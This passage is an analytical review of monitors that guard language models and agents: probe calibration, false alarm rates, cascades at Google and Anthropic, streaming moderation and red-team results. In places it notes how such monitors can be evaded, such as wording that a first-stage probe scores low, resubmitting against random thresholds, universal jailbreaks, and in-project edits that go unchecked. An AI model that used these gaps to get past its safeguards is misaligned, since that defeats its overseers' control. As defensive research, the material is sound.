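The monitor caught between 56% and 93% of failed runs, averaged within each benchmark, but an alarm may come too late to be useful. A simple statistical baseline caught every failed run on three of the benchmarks, but on average only 4% to 8% of the run remained by then. On τ²-Bench, the monitor caught 99.7% of failures when trained to predict those within three steps, with an average of 17% of the run left. When trained to predict failure at any later point, it caught 88%, with 55% of the run left. An operator who wants to prevent an unsafe payment may prefer the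 version that warns earlier.

A score calibrated at each step can still raise too many false alarms over a whole task. In *E-valuator*, Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2025) used a language model to estimate after each step how likely the agent was to succeed, and raised an alarm if the estimate ever fell below a threshold. On HotpotQA, a question-answering dataset, a threshold meant to keep the false alarm rate to 40% gave a rate of 60%. Recalibrating the estimates to match observed success rates didn't reliably keep false alarms within the intended rate either. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) warns that an agent's earlier decisions change the situations it meets later, so scores at later steps may no longer match the calibration data.

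Setting the threshold on maxima did control false alarms on HotpotQA, but detection suffered. The rate fell to 12%, well below the permitted 40%, and the monitor caught only 36% of failed runs. Sadhuka and colleagues therefore replaced the raw score with a ratio:

M_t = (probability of the scores up to step t in a failing run) / (probability of the same scores in a successful run)

They estimate the ratio with a classifier trained on past runs. If 60% of all runs succeed but only 20% of those with scores like the current run's do, the ratio is (0.8/0.2) × (0.6/0.4) = 6. They then set a threshold using the highest ratio in each successful run. At the same 40% limit, this version had a 31% false alarm rate and caught 78% of failures.

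The ratio doesn't always justify the extra work. In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) compared it with a single threshold on mathematical reasoning and on harmful outputs. The two methods detected similar shares of wrong solutions, but the single threshold raised its alarms earlier. One possible reason the HotpotQA result differed is that its scores were probabilities that a language model wrote out as text. Many runs may have had identical scores, which would make a single threshold coarse.

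For harmfulness, the quality of the score mattered more than the choice between these methods. Schirmer and colleagues took conversations in which red-teamers attacked a model over several turns, and scored them after each turn with Llama Guard, a general safety classifier. False alarms stayed within the limits, but detection levelled off below 80%. Detection was close to 100% with a classifier trained to recognise harm token by token, on data from the same source as the test. That test used single-turn exchanges, which were probably easier, so training may not account for the whole difference.

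Results for web agents are weaker. In *Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals* (2026), the best monitor that used only visible behaviour detected about 44% of failing runs when allowed to wrongly stop up to 20% of successful ones. This figure is probably optimistic, because the researchers chose the threshold that worked best on the evaluated runs instead of fixing it beforehand.

#### Monitors that read activations

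Some developers already calibrate activation monitors on whole runs. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) describes a detector that measures how far each step's activation lies from the average over successful runs. It combines the largest distance in a run with signals from the tools and text, and sets its threshold at a simple percentile of the combined scores of successful runs. This percentile has no margin for a small sample, so it offers neither guarantee in the table above.

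*Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) applies probes to robot controllers and does include such a margin. It also describes a threshold that changes over time, following the average score of successful runs with a wider margin where those runs vary more. This could suit agents whose scores rise on harmless tasks as tool output accumulates. A single threshold high enough to avoid false alarms in the last steps might miss an attack near the beginning.

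Developers also have to check which error a guarantee covers. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) considers agents that give a set of possible answers at each step, and limits the chance that any set omits the correct one. The agent might ask a person for help whenever a set contains more than one answer. The share of tasks in which it asks for help can be much higher than the guaranteed error rate, and that share determines the reviewers' workload.

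### Training for low false alarm rates

A developer can also change the probe's training objective so that fewer harmless tasks score as high as harmful ones. Ordinary training improves the scores of all examples, including harmless ones that would never come near the threshold. A partial-AUC objective counts only the part of the ROC curve below a chosen false alarm rate, so training concentrates on the highest-scoring harmless examples.

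Gao tried this on the refusal data, using the highest score for each request and counting only false alarm rates up to 10%. The AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10% setting detection rose from 77.8% to 81.1% and false alarms fell from 8.7% to 6.7%. Choosing between the two probes by AUROC would have led a developer to pick the worse one for this purpose.

A separate version for the 5% setting reduced detection from 71.9% to 57.4%. This may be because a stricter limit leaves fewer harmless examples to learn from, but the experiment doesn't establish the cause. The experiment was exploratory, since Gao had already seen the test results, and it concerned refusals rather than harm. It justifies trying the objective on harmfulness probes, but the drop at 5% is discouraging for operators who need much lower false alarm rates.

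### Reducing the cost of a false alarm

An operator can also change what happens after an alarm. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has an "auto mode" in which a classifier approves or blocks actions in place of the user. The classifier is a prompted language model, not a probe, but its false alarms also add up over many steps. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, it wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless tool calls in a sample of 10,000. If errors were independent, a task with 100 harmless calls would have a 33% chance of at least one wrongful block.

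Anthropic acknowledges that this 0.4% rate would be a serious problem for long tasks if every false alarm ended the session. Instead, the system tells the agent why it blocked the action, and the agent looks for a safer way to continue. The system stops the agent and asks the user to step in only after three blocks in a row or 20 in total. At a 0.4% rate, 20 wrong blocks would take about 5,000 checked calls on average. Three in a row would be extremely rare if errors were independent, but an agent that retries a similar action may well be blocked again, so the three-block limit is more likely to interrupt harmless work.

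The system also doesn't run the classifier when the agent reads files or edits them inside the project, so a long task made up mostly of these steps has few chances of a false alarm. But this means the classifier can't block a harmful edit inside the project.

Sending every alarm to a person would be a poor solution. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers approved or rejected an agent's commands, including one that was plainly dangerous. They rejected the dangerous command about 17% of the time when it came early in a session, but only about 5% of the time after 50 or more prompts. The testers were reviewing routine permission requests rather than alarms, but people would probably become less careful in a similar way if nearly all of a monitor's alarms were false.

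At the software company Gusto, about 10% of sessions included at least one block. A system that ended a session at the first block would have stopped all of those sessions. Some of the blocks were correct, so the 10% isn't a false alarm rate.

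## Probes in production: screening, escalation and cost

A probe that blocked users on its own would need a much lower false alarm rate than most of the probes described so far. For instance, the rolling-means attention probe that Kramár and colleagues preferred flagged 1.23% of long harmless prompts. A company can still use such a probe as the first stage of a cascade, in which a classifier that needs little compute screens all traffic and passes some of it to one that needs more. A false alarm at the first stage then uses some extra computation and perhaps causes a short delay, but the user still gets an answer if the second stage classifies the prompt as harmless.

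### What the second stage adds to the cost

In their 2025 study of bioweapons prompts, Cunningham and colleagues calculated the cost of a cascade as

total cost = cost of stage 1 + f × cost of stage 2

where f is the share of harmless inputs that stage 1 passes on. They left harmful inputs out of the formula because they assumed that these make up a negligible part of real traffic.

In their illustrative figures, a first stage that uses more compute can pass on fewer inputs for the same total. An EMA probe adds 0.1% to the guarded model's compute, and a second stage as large as the guarded model adds 100% for each input it checks. If the probe passes on 4% of harmless inputs, the total added compute is 4.1%. A suffix probe adds 3%, so it could pass on only 1.1% for the same total. A classifier made by retraining only the guarded model's last layer adds 4.25%, which exceeds that total before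 any input reaches the second stage.

This explains why the EMA probe was the best first stage when the total was limited to 5%, although the retrained layer generally did better at higher limits. With either one, the cascade cost less than a tenth as much as the large classifier alone and performed almost as well.

Some cascades did slightly better than the large classifier alone. The researchers think this is because the two stages made different mistakes, so a first stage with a low threshold removed many of the large classifier's false alarms and few of its correct detections. They warn that the gain may disappear under attack. An attacker who finds wording that the probe scores low gets past the whole cascade, because the stronger classifier never sees the prompt.

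In these experiments, the cascade treated every input below the probe's threshold as harmless and used the large classifier for the rest. Cunningham and colleagues suggested two other designs: the probe alone could also be used to classify clearly harmful inputs, or the system could combine the scores from both stages. Google's researchers have since tested the first design, and Anthropic's production system combines the scores.

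### Google's cascade with two thresholds

In the cascade that Kramár and colleagues tested, the probe scores each prompt and the system compares the score with two thresholds:

- if the score is at or below the lower threshold, the prompt passes
- if the score is at or above the upper threshold, the system flags the prompt
- if the score is in between, a Gemini model reads the prompt and decides

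Most prompts never reach the language model, so the cost depends almost entirely on how many score between the two thresholds and are sent to it. The simplest approach is to set the thresholds at equal distances from the probe's ordinary threshold. However, the probe may be much more reliable at one end of its range than at the other, so the two thresholds were allowed to move separately.

To find good pairs, they first send every prompt in a validation set to the language model. They then let the probe classify prompts from both ends of its score range instead, and calculate how the number of errors changes. The two ends don't affect each other, so at each step the method can choose whichever group of prompts adds the fewest errors per language model call saved. The following invented example has 1,000 prompts and, for simplicity, counts all errors equally.

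| Prompts the probe decides | Prompts sent to the language model | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 20 |
| The 100 with the highest scores | 900 | 19 |
| Those, and the 800 with the lowest scores | 100 | 17 |
| Those, and the 50 with the next lowest scores | 50 | 19 |
| All | 0 | 23 |

The cascade makes the fewest errors when it sends 10% of prompts to the language model, but sending 5% is enough to do better than the language model alone.

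The cascade can make fewer errors because the probe is sometimes right when the language model is wrong. In the Gemini tests, for example, Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 14.09% of short harmless security questions, while the rolling-means attention probe flagged 6.71%. If the probe gives such a question a very low score, the cascade lets it through without sending it to Flash.

An operator could also get intermediate costs by choosing at random between two pairs of thresholds for each prompt. Kramár and colleagues show that this is never necessary for the policy with the lowest error. They also point out that randomness could help an attacker, who can resubmit a prompt until it gets through.

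#### Results on Gemini 2.5 Flash

The rolling-means attention probe alone had a weighted test error of 2.64%, at less than one ten-thousandth of the cost of a language model. Flash had an error of 2.04%. Combining them gave a lower error than either alone, and Kramár and colleagues report that a cascade can beat Flash at about one fiftieth of its cost.

The paper gives inconsistent figures for the share of prompts that the cascade with the lowest error sends to Flash, with 8% in the main text and about 3% in an appendix. Neither matches a cost of one fiftieth, which would imply 2% if all prompts cost the same. The cost figure may describe a cascade that defers fewer prompts and only just beats Flash, like the one with 50 calls in the invented example. The prompts sent to Flash may also have been shorter than average.

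The share would probably be different on real traffic. Attacks make up more than a third of the test prompts counted in the paper, whereas nearly all requests to a public service are harmless and most have nothing to do with security.

The error bars are wide, and most of the cascades they compared have overlapping 95% intervals. The researchers therefore advise caution about the order of the methods. Their calculation of the cascade's interval is also rough, because it starts from this approximation, where d is the share of prompts sent to Flash:

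cascade error ≈ (1 − d) × probe error + d × Flash error

With d at 8%, this gives 2.59%, which is worse than Flash alone. The formula treats the deferred prompts as a random sample, but the cascade defers the prompts that the probe is unsure about. The formula may reasonably estimate the interval's width, but we can't use it to judge whether the improvement over Flash is real.

The researchers also plotted results for many thresholds on the test data and then picked the best points. They don't consider this a problem because they varied only one parameter. We think it still makes the lowest error look slightly lower than it would be on new data, particularly when the differences are this small.

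The cascade's cost advantage is much more certain than its accuracy advantage, because it would avoid most calls to Flash even if it were only about as accurate as Flash. Flash was also a better second stage than the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro at every cost level, even though the researchers counted Pro's reasoning tokens as free.

#### Deployment in Gemini

Kramár and colleagues say their findings informed Google DeepMind's deployment of probes against cyberattack misuse in public versions of Gemini. They describe the deployment as successful but don't say which probe design Google deployed, whether it uses a cascade, or how often it flags real traffic. Their test results therefore don't show how the deployed probes perform in production. They also found that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success rate of adaptive attacks.

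### Why a few long prompts can dominate the cost

The second stage's cost depends mainly on how many tokens the probe sends it, and the share of tokens sent can be very different from the share of prompts. Suppose a service receives 99 prompts of 1,000 tokens and one of 900,000. If the probe sends only the long prompt to the second stage, it sends 1% of the prompts but 90% of the tokens.

We can estimate the second stage's workload from the false alarm rates in the Gemini study. The rolling-means attention probe flagged 0.7% of short ordinary prompts and 1.23% of long ones, and the EMA probe flagged 1.01% and 13.55%. If the probe passes on every prompt it flags, the expected number of tokens for the rolling-means attention probe is

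99,000 × 0.007 + 900,000 × 0.0123 ≈ 11,800

and for the EMA probe it is

99,000 × 0.0101 + 900,000 × 0.1355 ≈ 123,000

out of a total of 999,000.

| Probe | Prompts passed on | Tokens passed on |
|---|---|---|
| Rolling-means attention | 0.7% | 1.2% |
| EMA | 1.1% | 12.3% |

The two probes pass on similar shares of prompts, but the EMA probe passes on far more tokens, which makes the second stage about ten times as expensive. Long prompts account for 99% of that expense. A company that measured only the share of prompts passed on could badly underestimate its costs.

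These rates come from thresholds the researchers chose for probes working alone. In a cascade, the lower threshold would normally be less strict so that fewer attacks get past the first stage, and both probes would pass on more inputs. The estimate also assumes that every token requires the same computation, but language models usually need more per token on very long inputs.

A good first-stage probe has to catch attacks as well as limit how much text goes to the second stage. On the same traffic, the mean-pooled probe would send on only about 0.6% of tokens, half as many as the rolling-means attention probe. But at that threshold it missed 99% of long attacks, which would therefore never reach the second stage.

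An operator could reduce the cost of long prompts by sending the second-stage classifier only the text around the highest-scoring token. Probes that keep the maximum score already identify that token. However, the classifier would not receive the rest of the document, which it needs when an attacker has split a request into harmless-looking parts.

### Anthropic's production system

The system that Cunningham and colleagues describe in *Constitutional Classifiers++* judges the conversation as a whole, including the model's answer. It guards Claude Sonnet 4.5 and works in this order:

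1. A linear probe scores each exchange while the model writes its answer.
2. If the score stays below a threshold, the answer continues as normal.
3. If the score exceeds the threshold, the system sends the exchange to a separate classifier, a fine-tuned version of the smaller model Claude Haiku 4.5.
4. The system combines the two scores, before applying the sigmoid function to either, and refuses if the result is too high.

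The combined score is

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Suppose the system refuses when the final score is above 0. If the probe gives an exchange a score of 2 and the classifier gives it −4, the final score is −0.7 and the answer continues. If the probe's score is 6 instead, the final score is 1.5 and the system refuses, even though the classifier rated the exchange harmless. In Google's cascade, by contrast, the language model's classification is final for any prompt that reaches it.

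#### Why the system keeps the probe's score

Cunningham and colleagues also compared the probe with two separate classifiers on the red-team exchanges they had used to choose its training method, again setting every threshold to flag 0.1% of WildChat conversations. About 1.4% of attacks succeeded against the probe, fewer than against a classifier a third the size of the Haiku one and slightly more than against the Haiku classifier. The probe flagged more harmless scientific requests, which is a good reason not to let it refuse requests by itself.

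Averaging the scores of the probe and the Haiku classifier stopped more attacks than either did alone. It also did better than combining the two separate classifiers, which takes more compute. The probe and the Haiku classifier ranked attacks less similarly than the two separate classifiers did. This suggests that the probe makes different mistakes and so adds information that a second separate classifier mostly would not.

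The researchers chose the best weights for each pair on the test data, which slightly favours the combined systems. Equal weights did almost as well when combining the probe with the Haiku classifier, so the choice of weights probably explains very little of the improvement.

In *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary of this work for general readers, Anthropic also says that probes are harder to fool because attackers can't easily manipulate a model's internal representations. The tests support this only indirectly. The red-teamers whose exchanges make up the collection were not attacking the probe, and later red-teamers attacked the complete system, so their results don't show how the probe would perform alone.

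#### Which figures belong to which system

*Constitutional Classifiers++* describes four systems that Anthropic developed one after another, and their figures are easy to mix up. Compute is relative to the oldest system, which used separate input and output classifiers. The last column gives the number of high-risk vulnerabilities, meaning attacks that worked on most of the eight dangerous questions.

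| System | Compute | Traffic reaching stage 2 | Production traffic refused | Vulnerabilities found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | no second stage | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 attempts |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | no second stage | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 |
| Cascade of two separate classifiers | 27.8 | about 10% | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 |
| Production system with a probe | 3.5 | about 5.5% | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 |

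The production system uses about one fortieth as much compute as the exchange classifier and about one eighth as much as the cascade without a probe. Cunningham and colleagues also report a hundredfold saving in compute, but this comes from an experiment on the red-team collection with a probe on Claude Sonnet 4, and it is relative to running the Haiku classifier on all traffic. In production, 5.5% of traffic reaches the Haiku classifier, so the same comparison gives a saving of about eighteenfold.

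The probe cascade uses less compute than the older cascade for two reasons. The older cascade's first stage was a classifier that used about a third as much compute as its second stage. If running the second stage on all traffic takes 1 unit of compute, the older cascade takes 0.33 units for the first stage and 0.10 for running the second stage on 10% of traffic. The total is 0.43 units, about 77% of which goes to the first stage. Replacing the classifier with a probe removes almost all of the first stage's compute, which lowers the total to about 0.10. The probe also passes on only 5.5% of traffic, which lowers the total to about 0.055, or one eighth of the older cascade's compute.

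Anthropic estimates that the production system would add about 1% to the compute needed to serve Claude Opus 4.0. The first published version of the classifiers added 23.7%.

#### Refusals on real traffic

The production system's refusal and escalation rates come from a shadow deployment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic between December 1, 2025 and January 1, 2026. This means the system processed real traffic and recorded its decisions without changing what users saw. Anthropic's summary just calls this a deployment.

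Out of a million queries, the probe would send about 55,000 to the Haiku classifier, and the system would refuse about 500 of these. If the system refused every query that crossed the probe's first threshold, it would refuse about 110 times as many.

Anthropic describes the 0.05% as a refusal rate on harmless queries, but the paper defines it as the share of all queries refused. Some of those refusals may have been correct, so the system mistakenly refused at most 0.05% of all queries.

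Anthropic reports an 87% fall in refusals, measured against the 0.38% rate published for the first version of the classifiers. Its later implementation of the same two-classifier design had a refusal rate of only 0.073%, and the production system's rate is about a third lower than that. The probe has greatly reduced the computation the safeguards need, but the two systems immediately before it, the exchange classifier and the cascade without a probe, both refused less than the production system does.

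The 0.05% refusal rate is also an average over all queries, so it doesn't show how often the system refuses long inputs or agent tasks. If refusals were independent, a harmless task with 200 queries would have about a 10% chance of at least one refusal, though refusals probably cluster in certain subjects.

#### Results of the red-teaming

Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the production system and made about 198,000 attempts. They found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours to discover. No attack got the system to answer all eight questions with at least half the detail that an unguarded model gave.

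The production system had the lowest discovery rate of the four, but testers found too few vulnerabilities to establish that it is the hardest to break. At the rate of the cascade without a probe, 198,000 attempts would produce about 1.7 vulnerabilities on average, and one or none almost half the time. Even at the oldest system's rate, they would produce one or none about 12% of the time. The systems also guarded different Claude models, and the researchers changed the questions and rewards between some rounds of testing.

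The results show that Anthropic could cut the cost eightfold without an obvious loss of protection, but they don't rule out a universal jailbreak, an attack that works across most dangerous questions. In the bounty programme for the cascade without a probe, red-teamers didn't find a jailbreak that got detailed answers to all eight questions. However, experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for that cascade, with considerable effort and automated tools.

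### Stopping an answer while the model writes it

A probe can raise an alarm while the model is still writing its answer, because the model computes new activations for every token. A monitor that waits for the complete answer can only raise an alarm after the user has had a chance to read it. The simplest rule for a probe, which Schirmer and colleagues use, is to raise an alarm the first time a score crosses the threshold. The operator can then stop the answer, send it to a stronger classifier or ask a person to review it.

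Li and Xue (2026), in *Hidden-State Probes as a Practical Recipe for Streaming Moderation of LLM Outputs*, give detailed settings for such a monitor. Unlike Anthropic's production system, theirs lets the probe make the final decision. They tested it on a reasoning model with 8 billion parameters, a Qwen3 model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, and recommend the following:

- read the activations of layer 21 with a small neural network
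- compute a score for every second token
- keep the highest score in a sliding window of 10
- count how often this highest score reaches 2.0, and stop the answer when the count reaches 20

The probe uses layer 21 because accuracy rose sharply between layers 18 and 21 and improved little after that. Its training labels came from Qwen3Guard, a separate language model that judges whether text is safe, so the probe learned to reproduce that model's decisions.

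#### How the trigger behaves

The count of 20 should prevent a single stray score from stopping an answer, but the sliding window weakens this protection. If the window holds the last 10 scores, one stray high score stays in it for 10 readings and adds 10 to the count. A second stray score anywhere later in the answer adds another 10 and stops the answer. If the window instead covers 10 tokens, or five scores, it takes four stray scores. The count never goes back down, so a long harmless answer has more chances of reaching 20 than a short one.

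Li and Xue also tried triggers that would be less sensitive to length. One requires the crossings to be consecutive, and another lets the count decay over time. Their recommendation may still suit the answers they tested, which had at most 1,024 tokens, but an operator with much longer outputs should check these alternatives.

The trigger also takes time. If the probe scores every second token, 20 crossings take about 40 tokens, so the user could see a sentence or two of harmful text before the answer stops. Generating a few dozen tokens before showing them to the user would avoid this but add a short delay.

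#### How often to compute a score

Scoring every second token instead of every token changed F1 by no more than one point on each of three datasets and reduced false alarms. Scoring every fifth token lowered F1 by another 2 to 6 points. When the probe scored every hundredth token, it caught only 19% to 27% of unsafe answers, because unsafe passages were often 10 to 100 tokens long and many fell between the scored tokens.

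Reading fewer tokens saves little time or computation, because the probe uses little of either. Li and Xue found that the probe added about 0.1 milliseconds of delay per answer, while a guard model that reads the finished text added roughly half a second. A guard model designed to work during generation added 40 to 54 milliseconds and needed a second graphics processor. The probe required about 0.6 billion arithmetic operations per request, compared with 1.3 to 8 trillion for the guard models.

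#### Accuracy of the streaming probe

On Li and Xue's own Chinese dataset, the probe stopped about 92% of unsafe answers within the first fifth of their tokens. Most of the rest contained disguised wording, such as words that sound like forbidden ones, and often became clearly unsafe only near the end.

This result is optimistic in two respects. The evaluation labels came from the same guard model as the training labels, and the researchers tuned the trigger separately for each dataset, trying about 20,000 combinations of settings and keeping the one with the highest F1 score.

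A test on 1,000 human-labelled answers from the public BeaverTails dataset, half of them unsafe, is more informative. At its default threshold, the probe caught only 35% of the unsafe answers. With a threshold chosen to maximise F1, it caught 79%, and 80% of its alarms were correct. Both guard models had F1 scores of about 0.85, compared with 0.795 for the probe.

Since half of the answers were safe, these figures imply that the probe flagged about 20% of safe answers at the higher detection rate and under 3% at the default threshold. Safe answers in a safety dataset are probably harder to classify than ordinary ones, but a probe with error rates like these still shouldn't decide refusals alone on a public service. Li and Xue suggest screening all answers with the probe and running a full guard model only on the few it flags. They haven't tested the probe against adaptive attacks.

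Better training may close part of the gap. Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Judgment to Interference*, argue that monitors often do badly on unfinished answers because developers trained them on complete ones. They trained a monitor with labels for individual tokens as well as whole answers. It reached an F1 score above 0.95 after reading the first 18% of an answer on average, which is about as good as judging the complete text.

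*AERIC* (2026) presents a monitor for conversations in which harm is only implied. The monitor checks whether the activations have moved towards an unsafe continuation, compared with safe answers to the same kind of prompt. It had a higher AUROC than a streaming guard model with 4 billion parameters. However, the comparison used balanced test sets, and AUROC is a poor guide to detection at very low false alarm rates.

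#### Running several probes at once

A company may want separate probes for cyberattacks, biological weapons and injected instructions. *GateWatch* (2026) describes how to run several together inside the software that serves the language model. Its probes apply logical rules to features that a sparse autoencoder extracts from the activations. Before the model starts, the system lists the features each probe needs and removes duplicates. It then computes each feature once, as soon as the model has processed the relevant layer, and shares the result among the probes.

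Running several probes on the same features adds little computation, but each probe raises its own false alarms. If three probes each send 2% of harmless traffic to the second stage, that stage has to process between 2% and 6% of harmless traffic, depending on how much the false alarms overlap. In a cascade, the extra second-stage calls would probably use far more computation than the extra probes.
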